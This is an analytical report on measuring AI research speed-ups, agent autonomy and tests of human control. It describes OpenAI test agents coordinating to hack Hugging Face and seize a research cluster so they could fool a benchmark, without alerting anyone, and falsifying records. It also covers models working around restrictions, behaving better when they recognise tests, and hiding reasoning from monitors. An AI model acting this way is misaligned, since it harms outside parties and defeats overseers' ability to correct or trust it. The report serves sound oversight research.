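After weeks of using AI, the programmers still believed it had made them faster. Yet they were good at judging which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be perfect). Self-reports may therefore be more useful for comparing tasks than for measuring how much AI helps.

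Screen recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them also contributed to the slowdown. They caution that AI could still speed up people working on new or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could help even in this setting.

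### Programmers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It cut the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

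The trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial will show no benefit.

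METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Another option is to have each person use AI for all tasks or for none, but people who rely on AI would then be even less willing to join.

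Surveys now tend to overstate how much AI speeds up work, which can falsely suggest that research is being automated. Productivity trials tend to understate the speed-up when they lose the participants keenest to use AI, so they can fail to detect automation that is happening.

### What "four times the output" means

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and it cites METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

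METR had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey on model use. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

Productivity estimates depend heavily on what "output" means. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes two questions. One is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. The other is how much faster people would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. The first gives a higher number because people shift towards tasks that AI makes easy. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish in one week what would take four weeks by hand, but half of it is tidying up that nobody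 would otherwise have bothered to do. The answer to the first question is four, but the useful gain is closer to two.

Anthropic asks about projects people would have pursued regardless, which should remove some of this bias. In April, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 on the stricter definition, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. His figure is also a judgement, made without access to the company's internal data.

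Surveys are most useful when there is little other evidence, as with an unreleased model. Greenblatt would prefer answers from employees who understand the exact question and have thought about it, even if they are not a representative sample. He also suggests that an outside group run the surveys so that companies' results are comparable. Repeating the same question could reveal a trend even if every answer were too high, as long as the answers were too high by about the same amount each time.

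The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the poll as one of several inputs. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding. He treats the second METR trial's weakest result, a speed-up of 1.04 times, as roughly a lower bound. He also considers Anthropic's fourfold figure and a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt.

### When coding is only half the job

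Even a correct estimate of faster coding can exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. Anthropic's article points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If coding makes up a share c of the original work and AI makes it s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI can't speed up the other half. Coding ten times faster would cut the same work to 22 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, so output could at most double. For AI to quadruple output, coding would have to be at least three-quarters of the job, or AI would have to speed up the rest as well.

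Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, exceeds this limit because he allows for changes in researchers' mix of work. A researcher who can code ten experiments instead of one may learn more without thinking faster. He sees Anthropic's eightfold rise in code as evidence of this flexibility, since with a fixed mix the amount of code could at most have doubled. But his argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. He concedes that they may write extra code because AI makes it convenient or fun, and that his colleagues at METR generate plenty of barely useful code.

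### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code becomes finished software. It combined public records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub with data on their AI use. It then compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when such tools were less common.

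Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages of the work.

| What the programmers produced | Multiple of earlier output, all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
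| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, or versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate how easily extra code can substitute for that work at 0.25, on a scale where 0 means the two are needed in fixed proportions and 1 gives the formula Kwa used. With Kwa's other assumptions unchanged, using 0.25 instead of 1 reduces the uplift from an eightfold rise in code to 1.26, compared with 2.8 in Kwa's calculation.

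It is unclear which value suits AI research. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases could understate the gain. The data also leave out software that companies use only internally, and research code can be useful without anyone packaging it for the public.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

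To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and the gain grew as they used it more, so a short trial could miss much of the benefit. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer projects but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found on mature code.

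The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

As the company's output grew, a smaller share of it received human review. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

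Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate does not measure slower harm, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. If each change still needed as much checking as before, the total oversight needed had more than tripled, and only the automated reviewers could have provided the extra checking. The company's target of merged pull requests did not measure any of these effects.

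Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. Bodkin and colleagues found that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human reviewer. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when they adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

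### Forecasts of faster research

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how much all this will speed up AI research. The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms.

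The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the specialists' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' would be 18%. That result would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters but almost 1 for the specialists. These numbers are rough, because there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed enormously.

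Greenblatt made a more immediate estimate in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). At the start of April, he thought AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only "1.15x or 1.2x" as fast. In his model, better algorithms supply about two-thirds of progress and larger training runs the rest. With no extra compute for experiments,

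speed-up in progress = 2/3 × labour^0.55 + 1/3

Researchers working 1.55 times as fast would speed up progress by 1.18 times, and those working four times as fast would speed it up by about 1.75 times. He considered the second outcome very unlikely and said it would radically shorten his forecasts.

Seven months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Greenblatt's figure looks too low by comparison, though Anthropic's staff had stronger models by the autumn, and the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, is close to his estimate. Putting the poll's fourfold figure through his formula without his correction gives a result closer to METR's central estimate than his own.

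Anthropic's forecast was further off. According to Redwood Research, the company said in April that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing. Based on its poll, that would be an uplift of about fortyfold, whereas Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. When METR reported the doubling, Anthropic staff put the uplift at about twelvefold in informal polls.

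Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Experts expected AI to save programmers more than a third of their time in early 2025, but it slowed them down. In 2026, most errors were underestimates. Greenblatt had expected progress to be a bit slower than in 2025, but revised this to "a decent amount faster" in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate is several months ahead even of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had considered too fast.

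## How agents behave in real use, and what incidents show

Polls and trials mostly measure how much AI speeds people up. Records of real agent use can show how closely people supervise agents, and incidents show what can happen when supervision fails. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that build the agents, and they decide what to publish.

### How long agents run, and how often people step in

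Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* tracks the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

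Individual users may have given the agent more freedom even though the median turn length stayed flat. New users tend to supervise it more closely, so a large influx of them can hold the median down while existing users let it run longer. Turn length is also a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

Approval habits changed more clearly with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions set Claude Code to approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

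Users can trust an agent more and also interrupt it more often. While they approve each step, they can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once they switch approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic therefore takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching.

That is plausible, but people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue on their own. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

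Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also presents this as good news, since staff got better results with less effort. If oversight can be healthy whether interventions rise or fall, the number of interventions alone is very weak evidence of whether it is healthy (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

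An agent can also return control to the user by asking a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments. This check depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so it offers little protection when an agent is confidently doing the wrong thing.

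To look beyond one programming tool, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having a person involved in some way and 0.8% (about 8,000) as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

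Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement may be lower. But customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The data end in early 2026, before auto mode became the default for many Claude Code subscribers, so automatic approval is probably more common now.

### What outsiders can see

Independent researchers cannot see these sessions, but they can study the tools that people publish for agents. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein separated tools that read or analyse information from tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use.

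"Use" here means downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever ran the tool or whether a person approved each action. The figures are therefore better evidence of what agents have permission to access than of how autonomous they are. Most tools that let agents take actions support medium-stakes work, although tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of being built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein warns that if agents make tools for other agents, the supply may grow faster than people can oversee it.

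*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) compared 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It graded autonomy by the user's role, on the scale from operator to observer. Chat assistants mostly fell in the lower three levels. Agents that operate a web browser reached the top two levels, where the user at most approves certain steps. People design business agents step by step, but once in service, many of these agents respond to events such as a new email without anyone taking part.

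Developers of 20 of the 30 agents described a way to pause or stop them. Four agents that can act by themselves had no documented way to stop them. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may have controls that their makers never described, but a customer relying on public information often couldn't find out.

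### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task specifies a software weakness that the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and, for these tests, from the internet. It also ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do.

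Some of the tasks were impossible, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

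Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark, and the group expected the scoring system to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information that would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so submitting the flags would have been enough without the attack.

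Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One did so and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. About 1,200 agents could potentially have alerted OpenAI, but METR found no evidence that any of them warned a person. Its search found between three and six that considered doing so, but none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way.

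### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security system, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the attack, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

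OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual activity in its internal systems. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. The next day, staff connected this to the Hugging Face attack.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a similar message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Agents were communicating again within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

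OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring.

The delay reveals more about control than the attack does. A company with adequate oversight might still be surprised by a new kind of attack, but it would be much less likely to learn of it nine days after it began, and after the victim had published a report. The incident is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's oversight of its internal tests was inadequate in July 2026. It is weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, because in a later test based on the incident, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times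 less likely to break into infrastructure.

### What six days on site could not establish

Two METR researchers and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

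OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first message boards in May and most of the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also left out several larger questions:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its response had worked

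The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. METR caught the model making errors and sometimes adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified records in at least 7% of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones.

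The finding that no agent warned a person therefore depends on an imperfect search of a nearly complete record. A missed warning seems unlikely, because OpenAI's own account doesn't mention one either. The reasons for the agents' behaviour are much less certain. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Here, METR could interview staff and see most of the relevant transcripts, but it couldn't run the main model or search its training data.

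### Why incident counts can mislead

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels depend partly on whether incidents are isolated or widespread, but public incident counts are an imperfect measure of whether control is failing. Collections such as the AI Incident Database can include only what somebody has noticed and disclosed, and their totals also grow when people use agents more.

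Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 analysis, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Such growth can make incident counts misleading. If, hypothetically, public reports of agent incidents doubled in a year while the number of runs quadrupled, reports per run would fall by half.

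| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 2 | 1 |

Incidents have doubled, but the rate per run has halved. Twice as many incidents can mean twice the harm and twice the work for investigators, while the rate is a better guide to whether each run has become safer.

The rate can also mislead if the share of incidents that become public changes. If outsiders learned of 20% of incidents in the first year and 40% in the second, there were actually 100 incidents each year, and the true rate fell from 10 per million runs to 2.5. If the share instead fell to 10% because companies became more secretive, there were 400 incidents in the second year, and the true rate stayed at 10 per million. The apparent improvement would then come entirely from secrecy.

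In practice, the number of runs is unknown. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group the requests from its customers' agents into sessions, so even a model's developer may be unable to count the runs. Download counts like those Stein tracks are only a rough substitute.

It is also unclear whether to count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Those 700 were about 58% of the agents that used the message board, but less than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. Of the 533 agents established on the board before the attack, over 90% took part. The share of all agents is low because few found the board, though those that did were quick to join the attack.

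Reporting may be rising as well. In the same summer, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Two such disclosures could mean that agents now do this more often, that testers have started looking for it, or that testers have become more willing to admit it.

Disclosure is selective, and openness can make a product look worse. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. These included Claude Code, the only product with public information in all eight of their safety categories, and Manus AI, which tied for the least information. An agent with no reported incidents may not have been examined closely. Outside investigators also have to consider the effects of their reports. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other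 companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Legal reporting duties would help only with the events they cover. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The bill would require reports of a short list of serious events, such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, but only if they happen outside structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

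Each incident report could also state who noticed the problem and how long that took. In the attack on Hugging Face, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI's alert came 11 days after its agents set up their new message board. These details provide some evidence about control even when the number of runs is unknown.

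## Tests of whether human control keeps up

The attack on Hugging Face tested OpenAI's oversight by accident, but companies and outside groups also run deliberate tests of human control. Most of these tests examine how a model behaves, some examine the monitors that watch it, and almost none examine whether the people in charge understand the work they approve.

### GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests

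Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including staying within the limits they set. After the attack, OpenAI built a new alignment test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI planted a second copy of the hidden flag in a nearby service outside the task. Breaking into that service took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. An aligned model should leave that service alone, however often it fails at the assigned task.

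When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, apparently on the same test, and again 0% for Astra. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. It also did better than Sol on other tests in the system card.

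| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Persists after an automated reviewer blocks a command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office software, under the usual confirmation rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
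| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated staff coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI made most of these tests deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. For the last row, which comes closest to showing that, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had each model write the next turn while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off step-by-step approval without asking.

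Alignment test results can affect a company's decisions. OpenAI, for example, shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short. But a perfect score on one test may not carry over to a similar one. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

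### When a model recognises a test

Models' ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, can make them look safer than they are. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured misbehaviour = misbehaviour when unaware × (1 − share of runs recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of its test runs, the measured rate is 10%, and if it recognises 90%, the rate is 2%. A successor that is better at spotting tests would therefore appear better aligned, even if it behaved no better in real use.

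Evaluation awareness has been rising by the available measures, which count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol.

Apollo also gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction, because evaluation awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

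OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement on the coding tasks by excluding every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but the check could not exclude cases in which a model was aware of a test without mentioning it.

Astra's 0% attack rate on the planted service is harder to explain away than a low rate would be. If Astra had been inclined to attack and had recognised only half of the runs as tests, it would still have attacked in some of the others. Either it avoids this kind of cheating, at least in this setting, or it recognised nearly every run as a test. When Astra wrote about the test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also wrote about the planted service. This suggests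 that Astra was not simply better at recognising the service as bait, unless it did so without saying so.

Training may also have taught a model to behave well only in situations that resemble tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind and built several of the other tests after training ended. But it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arose in other tasks. That could have taught Astra to respect limits in general, as OpenAI wants, or only to be cautious in a narrower range of situations.

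The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a perfect score of 0% supports good alignment. Suppose a well-aligned model would get this score nine times out of ten, and a model that behaves only when it suspects a test would get it six times out of ten. The ratio would then be just 1.5 in favour of good alignment. These numbers are invented, and the true ratio depends on how well the model can tell tests from real work.

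Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation. Astra often considered whether the British institute's test was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the test was simulated, the 12% figure overstates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

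### What written reasoning reveals

Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, for signs of bad intent. This matters most when an action is ambiguous. For example, if a model does poorly on a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose.

OpenAI measures how useful this reasoning is by having one model do a task and a second model answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether it exploited a flaw in the scoring. The measure combines two rates:

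score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

When the same monitor read both models' reasoning, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in a few tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of that difference to faults in the tests.

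Written reasoning can become less informative in several ways, one of which is that models need it less. OpenAI reports findings by the British institute which suggest that the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When a model can do harder work without writing anything down, a monitor can only examine its actions.

Models are also gaining control over their written reasoning. One set of tests instructs a model to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the rule in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Because the instructions are harmless, the scores measure how well models can control their reasoning,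 not whether they are inclined to deceive. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misconduct, Astra evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning more often than Sol did. A monitor designed for the test, with access to the full record, caught almost all of the misconduct.

Training can also damage the evidence. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to stop writing that reasoning down without changing what it does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, highlights a disclosure that the company had exposed written reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not established why.

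Less readable reasoning also makes the alignment results harder to trust. OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks, so some of Astra's 53% drop in serious flags may have come from less readable reasoning rather than better behaviour. Measured evaluation awareness could likewise fall even as models become more aware of being tested, if they write less about their suspicions.

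OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It says it will not let the decline pass a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. The limit would be a useful trigger if OpenAI published its value.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, an approach called interpretability that doesn't depend on what the model writes. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason for the change is concern about written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing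 out its thinking.

Some of the team's tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and researchers usually have no independent record of what the activity represented to check it against.

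Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability methods could help with practical problems such as evaluation awareness, which Anthropic used them to study in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testers could reliably detect when a model suspects it is being watched but doesn't say so in its reasoning, they could discard those runs, which they can't identify by reading the reasoning alone.

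### METR's review of a "low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence of this kind to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other forms of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

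Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

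METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR did not independently test the models or the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Limited capability, like a short time horizon, is reassuring only until a stronger model arrives. Within weeks of agreeing, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If low risk rests mainly on limited capability, monitoring and alignment evidence have to improve before capability does.

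*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between its two reports of 2026. The commentary also says that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier that guards against chemical and biological misuse. Although this was a different safeguard, a fault that goes unnoticed for that long is direct evidence about how well a company checks its own controls.

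### Whether people understand what they approve

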